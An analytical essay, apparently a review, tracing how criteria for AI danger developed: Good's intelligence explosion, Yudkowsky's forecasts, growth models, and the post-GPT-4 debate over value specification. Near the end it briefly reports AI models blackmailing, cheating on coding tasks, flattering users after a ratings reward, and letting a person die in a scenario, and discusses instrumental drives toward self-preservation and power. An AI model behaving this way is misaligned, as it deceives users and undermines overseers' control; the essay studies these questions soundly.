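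A better criticism is that some of Yudkowsky's beliefs stayed the same despite the reversals. In 1999, he believed that nanotechnology was about to kill everyone, that hardly anybody understood this, and that the remedy was an institute like the one he was proposing. In the early 2000s, he believed the same about AI. The institute went from building superintelligence to studying how to make it safe, and in 2024 it turned mainly to campaigning against it. On this view, his fixed belief was that catastrophe was near and his work was needed, while the particular threat could change.

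The reversal can't refute this criticism, because someone who mainly needed his project to matter could change threats as easily as someone who followed the argument. What Yudkowsky said when the argument conflicted with his project can distinguish the two. In December 2002 he offered his ideas to other people's organisations for an entirely different approach. A few years later he told Legg that he would not race, even though Legg thought this would make Yudkowsky's work irrelevant. In 2022 he announced that the problem his institute existed to solve would not be solved. Someone who mainly needed his project to matter would have found it easier to say something else each time. The criticism also fits Good and Bostrom badly. In 1998 Good had no project to protect and thought nothing could be done, while Bostrom wrote in a 2026 paper that even a large risk of catastrophe may be worth taking.

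The remaining criticism concerns urgency. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that a self-improving AI was needed by about 2010 to beat more destructive technologies. The date passed without such an AI, and no such technology destroyed anything. Cormac, an early commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, asked how much Yudkowsky's gross past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac found it odd that someone so open about his mistakes still wrote as if he had never admitted one.

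How much Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster matters depends on the claim. It has no bearing on the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, which anybody can check by thinking about clever criminals. But he mostly asks readers to trust his judgement on how soon the danger will arrive and how likely it is. He was sure of one deadline and wrong about it, so he should expect people to discount the next.

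## Intelligence that improves itself as a mark of danger

AI researchers wanted machines to improve themselves long before anyone considered this a danger. Self-improvement was one of the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched the field. Half a century later, Hall (2007) wrote in *Self-improving AI* that every attempt to build such a system had failed, and that the belief that a program could improve itself indefinitely had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". I. J. Good thought that a capable enough machine would succeed, and that progress would then become explosive.

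### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good needed only a few lines for his 1965 argument. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

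The first step is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. The third is slightly ambiguous, because Good doesn't say what the new machines would be better than. If he meant better than anything people could design, the step follows immediately. If he meant better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, it needs a further argument. People designed that machine, presumably as well as they could, and it is better at design than they are, so it should be able to improve on their best effort. This gives one new generation, provided that a better design exists.

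The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before. The scores go 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, and never reach 200. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but there is no intelligence explosion. Good needed a further premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper *The Singularity* starts from Good's argument, called this premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

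Good's definition also has a threshold but no test for whether a machine has passed it. Showing that a machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities would require trying it on every one, and Good didn't say what lesser evidence would be enough.

He had come closer to something measurable three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby. A little more money would buy the equal of the baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at this stage, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than ever before in any science. The note cites a page in a 1951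 statistics journal, so he seems to have traced the idea back at least that far.

The 1962 chapter is mostly cheerful. In it, Good thought that medicine would make giant strides every month, and the problems he foresaw were overpopulation (because nobody would die of disease) and unemployment. He also anticipated two objections. The first was that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The second was that there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he considered it "odds on" that there wasn't.

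In the same chapter, Good gave a rare example of a marker that anyone could observe. He wanted to know how far the uses of AI would spread before they levelled off, and he thought this depended on whether people could program a computer in ordinary typed language. They would be able to, he wrote, if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, since both required a deep analysis of meaning. This has held up rather well. Language models translate fluently, and people now write programs by telling them in plain English what they want. But Good meant it as a marker of usefulness, not of danger. Anyone who had treated it as an alarm would have heard it go off in the early 2020s without an explosion following at once. (Good's guess for the whole development was 1978.)

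### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2006) had already believed for some years that AI was dangerous when he drafted the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008. He wrote that he had "given my own conclusions and done my best to support them". He was explaining why he cited so little, as he knew of no major works on the subject, though a critic could quote the line as an admission that his conclusions came first. He didn't choose self-improvement to support his fears, since his hopeful plan of 1999 had already relied on it.

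In the draft, Yudkowsky uses an example from physics to answer people who thought that AI could not advance suddenly because AI research had always been slow. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago finished a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in which each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. The reaction depended on a number called *k*, the average number of further splittings that each one causes. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand splittings cause 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. The physicists had added bricks at a steady pace, and nothing dramatic happened until *k* crossed 1.

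Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might work the same way. If each improvement to an AI triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, progress dies out, but if it triggers 1.0006, the improvements keep multiplying. He argued that neither evolution nor human science strongly improves itself in this way. Scientific discoveries help people make more discoveries, but people still make them with much the same brains as ten thousand years ago, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries.

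Yudkowsky (2013) retold the story with more of the physics in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The Chicago pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until Fermi shut it down. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without that delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. So the people in charge need to know how long each round takes, as well as *k*, to work out how much time they will have.

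The comparison explains the argument well but is poor evidence for it. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and Yudkowsky concedes that we shouldn't expect predictions as exact as Fermi's. He also says he isn't arguing by analogy. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* similarly objects that self-improving AI differs in nature from a chain reaction. Yudkowsky himself points out that uranium doesn't try to push the control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals of its own might, which makes the AI case worse.

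In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky replaced the comparison with a question from economics. He asked what returns an AI would get on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning using intelligence to produce more intelligence through bigger or faster computers or better algorithms. He sketched an argument for each of three possible answers.

The returns on self-improvement might be poor. In many computer science problems, each further step of improvement takes far more computing than the one before, so that work *w* yields a gain of only log(*w*). An AI that put in a million units of work would then get back about 13.8 units, and adding these to the original million would raise its next result by about 0.00001. On this view, millions of copies of a genius accomplish little more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone. If the returns are moderate, AI will speed up the world economy without pulling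 far ahead of it. Yudkowsky cited human evolution in support of high returns, because it apparently didn't need ten times as long for each new step in intelligence.

Yudkowsky improved on Good's "unquestionably" by treating the missing premise as an open question. He asked each side to write down the curve it assumed so that historical observations could refute it.

### What the curves look like

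A standard equation shows how much depends on the returns:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵃ

In the equation d*I*/d*t* = *cIᵃ*, *I* is some measure of an AI's intelligence, d*I*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, *c* sets the general pace, and *a* describes how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. If *a* is 1, doubling *I* doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *a* is below 1, doubling *I* less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If *a* is above 1, doubling *I* more than doubles the speed, and *I* passes every finite value before a definite date.

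The table starts each curve at *I* = 1 with the same initial growth rate of 10% a year.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| *a* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| *a* = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 400 | infinite |

After five years, the three curves are so close together that any realistic measurement error would hide the difference, though after 19 years they are far apart. This makes it hard to get a warning from the curve alone, because observations early enough to be useful are the least helpful for distinguishing the cases.

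The philosopher Toby Ord examined this family of equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such a model think it may fit for a while and that something will then interrupt it. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If d*I*/d*t* = *I* log *I*, for instance, growth is doubly exponential, but *I* is finite on every date.

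Ord's main contribution concerns what he calls generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. If each generation takes six months, only twenty fit into ten years, and twenty finite gains add up to a finite gain, however large each one is. A true runaway requires generations to keep shortening towards zero. If the first takes six months, the second three months, and each later one half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a single year. Real generations involve training runs and experiments, which take time, so Ord concludes that this kind of runaway is harder to get than recent economic models imply. People can also observe generation time. If it stopped shrinking, that would count against an unlimited runaway, though not against a very fast rise.

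A more basic problem with the equation is that *I* has no agreed unit. Measuring the logarithm of *I* instead turns exponential growth into a straight line, so a claim about the exponent means little until people agree on what they are measuring.

Some recent modellers avoid this difficulty by measuring how efficiently AI systems use computers instead of how intelligent they are. If programs become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. In the version that Ord describes, with the supply of computers fixed, the exponent becomes

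*a* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

where *λ* measures how much extra researchers add to progress (they duplicate one another's work, so it is at most 1) and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth runs away if *λ* is larger than *β*. Economists can try to estimate both numbers, but the subject has changed. Good imagined machines that grow ever more intelligent, while this model describes ever more machines of roughly human ability. Ord says that it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion at all, though he thinks it may serve as a lower limit on one.

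### Hanson's objection

In late 2008, in a series of blog posts later collected as a book, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI with general abilities could improve itself very quickly. People in the debate called this "foom". Hanson expected improvement to be spread across the economy. In one post he imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving tools and keeps the best ones for itself. Its tools improve one another, so in principle it might outgrow everybody else. Real companies don't, because they depend on thousands of others for parts, customers and ideas, and useful inventions leak out.

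Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes a version of this view that he attributes to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. In this version, a single AI has little effect compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. The first AIs are expensive and do a small share of the thinking. They gradually do more as they get cheaper, and growth speeds up everywhere at once. The acceleration could still be enormous, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with roughly twenty years now.

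The two therefore disagreed more about where the gains would go than about whether machines would speed up progress. If most of an AI's improvements come from its own work on itself, one project could leave the rest of the world behind. If most come from chips, data and ideas that others supply, each project's progress also helps its rivals. So far, the evidence seems to fit Hanson's view better, since several companies sell systems of similar ability and all of them depend on outside suppliers. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody has yet built the kind of AI they were arguing about, and that a lead would open up only after *k* crossed 1. That answer is consistent with what he wrote in 2006, but it also means that the present spread of AI across companies can't be evidence for or against his view.

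### What happened to the sudden jump

Early arguments used the prospect of a sudden jump in intelligence partly to show that the problem was urgent. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which people have fifty years to work alongside AIs of average human ability, testing and correcting them. It concludes that there would then be little point in planning now, since later generations would have far more resources to plan with. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote more cautiously that an intelligence explosion "may be sudden". They acknowledged that the easiest improvements come first and later ones might be harder, but they suspected that by the time anyone wrote the right software, there would be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

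By 2019, many people who worried about AI no longer based their arguments on a sudden jump in capability. Tom Adamczewski described the change that year in his essay *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*. He wrote that Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that such a jump, combined with the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals, made catastrophe likely. Newer writers, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, still worried about goals but thought that people could lose control of the future gradually. Others worried about the misuse of AI or about war between great powers, neither of which requires a machine to have bad goals. Adamczewski wanted people to make clear which of these arguments motivated them.

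For the most part, the criterion changed because different people were making the argument, not because the same people moved the goalposts. Christiano did not first base his case on a jump and then retreat from it. Yudkowsky had already written in 2013 that an intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis" as a general speed-up of the economy, so by his own account an argument from gradual change replaces his criterion instead of weakening it. The timing also counts against the charge, because Adamczewski was describing a shift that happened more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

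The people who changed arguments without changing their level of alarm have more explaining to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2010 gave a sudden jump a 70% chance, and put the chance of disaster at 80% with a jump and 20% without one. Their overall chance of disaster was

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

If they later cut the chance of a jump to 10% and changed nothing else, the total should have fallen to 26%. To stay at 62%, they would have had to conclude that gradual change was far more dangerous than they had thought. They may have had a good reason to, since Christiano and others offered new arguments. But anyone who stopped believing in the jump and stayed just as worried should be able to say which argument convinced them that gradual change was more dangerous. Few people seem to have done this in public.

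Ord gives several reasons why self-improvement can be dangerous even without a jump. It could speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or public understanding. Each new model might also be so far ahead of the last that society never gets to learn from systems of intermediate strength. A single AI with bad goals could corrupt all of its successors. These concerns apply even to a modest acceleration, whether *a* is above or below 1.

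### Measuring the automation of AI research

For language models, people usually restate the criterion as the automation of AI research, asking how much of the work of building the next model the present model can do. This version was in print years before language models could write useful programs, although it can look like a revision made to fit them. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that "the first AI with humanlike AI research abilities" might rapidly reach superintelligence. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the system starting the explosion might be below human level in most respects but have a special talent for coding and AI research. They all narrowed Good's threshold, which was surpassing people at everything, to the work of one profession.

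Since then the term has become looser. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to include cases in which people still do almost all the work, and cases in which the gains soon peter out. That is reasonable for a mathematical survey of possible growth curves, but it would make the term useless as a criterion for danger, because a system could meet the definition without ever becoming much more capable.

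AI companies have begun to publish figures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress as its yardstick. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities.

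The share of research an AI does differs from how much it speeds the research up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. These estimates are rough, because supervising an AI takes time, which reduces the gain, but an AI can also run experiments that people would otherwise never have run, which increases it.

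Even a sustained doubling wouldn't show that the process reinforces itself. In the growth equation, it would double *c*, so that everything happens in half the time, but leave *a* unchanged. The company could have achieved much the same by hiring many more good researchers. Evidence of self-reinforcement would be a speed-up that keeps growing, with each model accelerating research more than the one before, while staff and computers stay fixed. Companies are adding computers as fast as they can, so an outsider who sees faster progress can't easily tell how much of it is due to the AI.

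In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In Fermi's terms, *k* is still below 1, meaning that each improvement brings less than one further improvement. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since AI can do a growing share of the research while *k* stays below 1. The finding doesn't show how far off that threshold is, and Yudkowsky's point about the pile was that the last few bricks before the threshold look much like the earlier ones.

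### The criterion against the four questions

The idea of self-improving machines predates the conclusion that they are dangerous. Good published it by 1962, decades before he came to suspect that machines would cause extinction, and the young Yudkowsky built his plans on it when he was strongly in favor of superintelligence. Self-improvement later came to seem dangerous because of a belief about machines' motives. Yudkowsky says in the 2013 report that a very rapid intelligence explosion isn't necessarily good or bad, because the outcome depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. Self-improvement by itself indicates only how quickly a machine might become powerful and how little time people might have to correct it.

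Someone who had never heard of AI could apply the criterion, but what it covers depends on how strictly they read it. A reactor's chain reaction grows, but the reactor doesn't design better reactors, and a virus evolves without changing how evolution works. Computers are a harder case because engineers have used them for decades to design better computers. If that counts as self-improvement, the world has lived with it for a long time without catastrophe. If the improvement has to reach the designer's own mind, computers used as tools don't qualify and a self-rewriting AI does. This strict reading could also cover people. Good wrote in 1962 that, if machine intelligence did have a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women, who might breed or engineer still cleverer ones. Each generation would take about twenty years, though, and that slowness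 would be a reason to worry less about any designer, human or machine.

The criterion has improved most in how well it can be tested. Good offered no test, and Yudkowsky asked for one in 2013 while warning that nobody should expect precision. People can now at least look for a self-sustaining loop and report that they haven't found it, as Cunningham and colleagues did. A long period in which AI did nearly all the research and progress didn't speed up would count against the theory. Until people agree on how long that period must be, the theory's defenders can keep saying that the speed-up hasn't happened yet.

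The wording of the criterion has changed from surpassing people at everything to doing AI research, which companies define as a share of the work or a multiple of its speed. The first change came before language models, so it can't have been a way of explaining them away. It also led to a definite prediction that machines would become useful AI researchers while they were still worse than people at many other things, and this is roughly what has happened. But that result supports the people who fear AI only if their opponents expected something else, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu were very unlikely to be surprised by it, given their line of business.

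## Goals that differ from human goals as a mark of danger

Self-improvement could make a machine powerful, but what it then did would depend on its goals, meaning the outcomes its choices steer towards. By this criterion, a very capable machine is dangerous if its goals differ from human ones. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each stated a version of the criterion before language models existed. But its supporters have defended it with several arguments over the years, and critics think they quietly dropped one when GPT-4 appeared.

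### From docile machines to arbitrary goals

Good wanted machines to have the aim of serving human beings (1959), and later wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (1965). These conditions differ because a machine that really aims to serve people hardly needs controlling, while a docile machine could have any aim, as long as it tells people how to restrain it and lets them do so. The docility condition is also slightly circular, because people would need a docile machine before they could learn from it how to keep one docile. Good didn't explain how to get the first one. Judging by their titles, most sections of the 1965 paper are about memory and meaning, and none is about docility. By 1970 he was less trusting. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he advised people to keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, "just as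 we should with politicians".

Two writers who were not trying to prove that AI would kill everyone had already described how giving a machine a purpose could go wrong. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, which lukeprog includes in the timeline, machines follow a rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", but end up interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising people who resist. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that if we use a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

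In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky separated the question of how to create a mind at or above the human level from whether creating it would do any good. He expected AI psychology to differ from human psychology in ways that depended partly on the designers. He planned for the machine to treat its programmers' statements about what is good as evidence of what they meant, rather than as a finished list of values, so that it could correct their mistakes.

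Yudkowsky's best-known example came in the 2006 draft on AI and global risk. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed in 2001 that engineers teach machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then make human happiness the goal of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a powerful enough AI with that network as its goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He compared this to an old story, possibly untrue, about an army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network learned to recognise the weather instead, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

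Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky quoted this reply in a 2008 post, *Magical Categories*, and answered that no training data could fully define a category like "good". Hibbard has turned out to be right about recognition, since language models that accept images easily tell a person from a drawing. But a system can recognise the difference between a happy person and a picture of one without having goals that depend on it, and much of the later dispute is over whether Yudkowsky meant that an AI would fail to recognise the difference or that its goals would not reflect it.

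Bostrom gave the criterion its standard academic form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal could in principle accompany almost any degree of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom listed surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them if nobody switches it off and it has more computers, and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make more paperclips under the same conditions.

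Together the theses imply that a superintelligence need not be kind, and that an unkind one would probably seek power. They don't imply that engineers will build an unkind one. That conclusion needs a further premise about how engineers choose and instil goals. Bostrom even described ways people might predict an AI's goals. One was inheritance, in which an AI copied from a human brain might keep that human's motives. Language models aren't copies of brains, but engineers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so human-like motives in one would not contradict anything Bostrom wrote in 2012.

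### Four claims about machines and human values

The later dispute is hard to follow because people run these claims together:

- An AI will not understand human values.
- Nobody can write down a function that expresses human values.
- An AI that understands human values will not therefore pursue them.
- A slightly wrong goal fails under strong optimization.

A function here is a rule that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number for how good the outcome is. Optimization means searching for the outcome with the highest number.

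In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and ask for outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and so on, but each restriction you add rules out only the disaster you have just thought of. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it shares all the standards you would use to judge the result.

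The story illustrates both the difficulty of writing values down and the danger of searching hard for the best score. A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose an AI rates plans with a function that is nearly right. One plan in a million exploits a flaw in the function and scores 100 despite being terrible, while all other plans score at most 90. An AI that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans has a 0.001% chance of picking a terrible one. If it picks from ten million plans, the chance is 99.995%. The function is the same in both cases, and tests of the weaker AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

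Treating goals that differ from human goals as a mark of danger depends on two assumptions. Some terrible plans have to score higher than every good one, and the AI has to look for the highest score instead of stopping at a plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump is defined so that both are true.

Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, discussed similar ideas in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016). He and a colleague also wrote a research agenda for their institute, MIRI, published in 2017. They thought programmers couldn't directly write out what people intend, just as they couldn't write a rule for recognising cats, but that a machine might learn either from examples. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

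| Claim | Who asserted it, and when | In what words |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not understand human values | None of these authors, about a superintelligence | Soares assumed the opposite in 2016, writing of agents "smart enough to understand natural language" |
| Nobody can write down a function that expresses them | Yudkowsky, 2007 | "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" |
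| | MIRI's agenda, 2017, of writing out intentions by hand | "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" |
| Understanding them does not lead to pursuing them | Good, 1965, by implication | "docile enough" |
| | Bostrom, 1998, and in general form in 2012 | "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral" |
| | Soares, 2016, of a machine that understands its designers | "would not necessarily act as intended" |
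| A slightly wrong goal fails under strong optimization | Yudkowsky, 2006 | a galaxy full of "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" |
| | Soares, 2017, of the broom | "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic" |

### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally typed. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think the problem easier than they used to. (This was two years before he, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their essay on unfalsifiable stories.)

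Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and that GPT-4 might not care about them. His claim was about having a function that people can use to judge outcomes. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. If MIRI had thought such a function was necessary and hard to get, and GPT-4 more or less supplied it, then part of the problem was easier than MIRI had expected.

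Yudkowsky replied in the comments that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was always getting something into the machine's preferences, as opposed to its predictions. He had stressed the complexity of human values because it makes the target smaller and harder to hit. On this view, better prediction does almost nothing to solve the problem. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4, and said this was why his old essays didn't spell out the distinction every time.

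Soares pointed to the abstract of his 2016 paper, where he had written that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, went through Barnett's quotations one by one and asked what anyone gained by consulting an AI about right and wrong, since people could always have consulted a human. He joked that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short.

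That comparison seems unfair to Barnett. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can read everything relevant and answer thousands of questions a minute. An AI could consult the model at every step, which would be impractical by phone.

The original passages favour MIRI on some points and Barnett on others. Barnett quoted Soares's 2016 remark that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In context, Soares meant finding the part of an AI's internal model that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the AI's own goals, so that the connection holds when the AI revises its model of what a person is. GPT-4 doesn't do that. In a 2016 talk that Barnett also cited, Yudkowsky described an AI with the goal of producing smiles. It discusses its plans with the programmers in fluent English and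 later realises that they wouldn't approve, so the problem is clearly not a lack of understanding.

But Yudkowsky used that story in explaining why anyone should expect the problem to be hard, and the mistake in it is a badly written goal. In the 2017 talk, Soares said the first difficulty with the broom was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. People who heard these talks could reasonably conclude that leaving something out of the goal was a large part of the danger. Bensinger recalled in 2023 that MIRI had thought of choosing the right values as a smallish part of the problem, and Soares put it at under 20%. Both statements date from after GPT-4, so they can't show how large a part it seemed beforehand.

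In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that its example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that the essay concerns the complexity of what an AI would need to want. The essay supports the second claim, since it ends by requiring a genie that shares your values. But it also discusses increasingly intelligent genies, and a reviewer of Barnett's post found the denial that it was a parable about AI implausible. The reviewer also thought that people in these circles, himself included, had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023. In his view, they had known that a superintelligence could work out human values but had expected it to kill everybody first, and they had not expected a harmless program to express those values in a usable form.

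MIRI's record is worst on predicting when AI would gain particular abilities. Yudkowsky had approved of someone's line that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. In 2023 a colleague of his conceded that they hadn't predicted such good language ability so early, before machines could match people at science. They denied that this failed prediction bore much on the danger.

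### Ordinary judgements and idealised ones

A commenter suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say they value when asked. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew far more and had thought far longer, which Yudkowsky called "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. GPT-4 can supply the ordinary judgements, as can any sensible adult, but working out the idealised ones would be more like making discoveries in moral philosophy.

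Yudkowsky's 2008 post fits the idealised reading, because he wrote there that people would need full moral arguments to settle most of the borderline cases. His 2007 essay fits the ordinary one, because he wrote there that a person's brain contains a finite description of all the judgements that person would make, and he seemed to ask for nothing more. Around 2015, MIRI's online encyclopedia also discussed giving an AI a single task, such as curing cancer without harming patients, which would only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that his standard was an AI that people could count on not to kill literally everyone, rather than one with perfect values. It would be inconsistent to accept that low standard when describing the danger and then require idealised values when judging GPT-4.

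Soares replied that the standard is low only for weak machines. He argued that a person's answers to moral dilemmas do not identify anything that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue as hard as it can, because they cover only situations people can imagine. This repeats the earlier claim about strong optimization, which GPT-4's good behavior does not test.

One commenter also made a more technical argument, in reply to the idea that a model which already has a concept of human values could easily come to pursue them. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that earns good scores, having that concept makes human values a simpler goal, but the model's other concepts make other goals simpler too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing human values from scratch takes 1,000 bits (yes-or-no choices) and describing "whatever people will approve of" takes 995. A model that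 already has both concepts may need only 20 bits to point to the first and 15 for the second. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, training favours the approval goal by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, in both cases. Nobody has measured the real numbers, and they could favour human values. But the argument shows why a machine's knowledge of what is good isn't enough by itself to make it likely to pursue it.

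Barnett restated his point a year later, writing that people around 2015 had imagined an AI that would carry out a flawed goal to its logical extreme, but that language models mostly act on what users intend. This is a fair description of chatbots, but chatbots mostly don't search through enormous numbers of plans for the highest score, so they don't meet the second assumption in the arithmetic above. The people who imagined a literal-minded optimizer were wrong about what early general-purpose AI would be like, though they may still be right about how optimizers would behave.

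### Alien drives or human vices

By 2025 the argument had shifted from AI systems' knowledge to their goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded people for having children, but people came to enjoy ice cream and use contraception. They argue that gradient descent likewise rewards a model for being helpful, but the model could end up with almost any goals. They think these "alien drives" would lead to helpful behavior most of the time, but not always.

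Barnett and colleagues answered that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing that a person learns. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, so it is more like a person learning. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

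Training is more precise than evolution, which should make it more predictable. The lending example is less convincing, because a child is born with a human brain already inclined to copy its elders and want their approval. Engineers are trying to produce those inclinations in a network that starts from random numbers. Many children also learn to say what their elders approve of about money and then lend at interest anyway.

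Besides the blackmail and the cheating on coding tasks, the book's online appendix cites several models that chose to let a person die in a fictional scenario, Grok's antisemitic outburst in which it called itself "MechaHitler", a ChatGPT update that made it extremely flattering, and chatbots that drove users into delusion or suicide. Barnett and colleagues describe all of this behaviour as human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person, and add that it is rare.

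Both theories predict recognisably human misbehaviour from a program that learned to talk by imitating people, so the resemblance does little to decide between them. It helps to look at how the behaviour arose, which OpenAI explained in the case of the flattery. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model learned to please people more than it helped them. People flatter too, but the model's flattery came from a slightly wrong target, much like the smiles in Yudkowsky's example. OpenAI noticed within days and withdrew the update, which is how Barnett and colleagues expect such failures to be handled.

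Yudkowsky and Soares also cite models' strange behaviour when users give them bizarre inputs designed to break their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this evidence, arguing that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate on inputs chosen to make it fail. But an AI that searches very widely for the best plan will come across unusual situations without anyone choosing them. Whether this matters depends on how AI systems come to plan, which was not evident from the chatbots of 2025.

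A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made a simpler objection to both sides. People's preferences differ, and any one person who became superintelligent might be a disaster for everyone else. So a machine's goals don't have to be alien to be dangerous. This weakens the defence that the bad behaviour is only human. It also suggests that the criterion's name is misleading, because the danger depends on whether the machine's goals conflict with those of the people who have to live with it, and another human's goals can also conflict with theirs.

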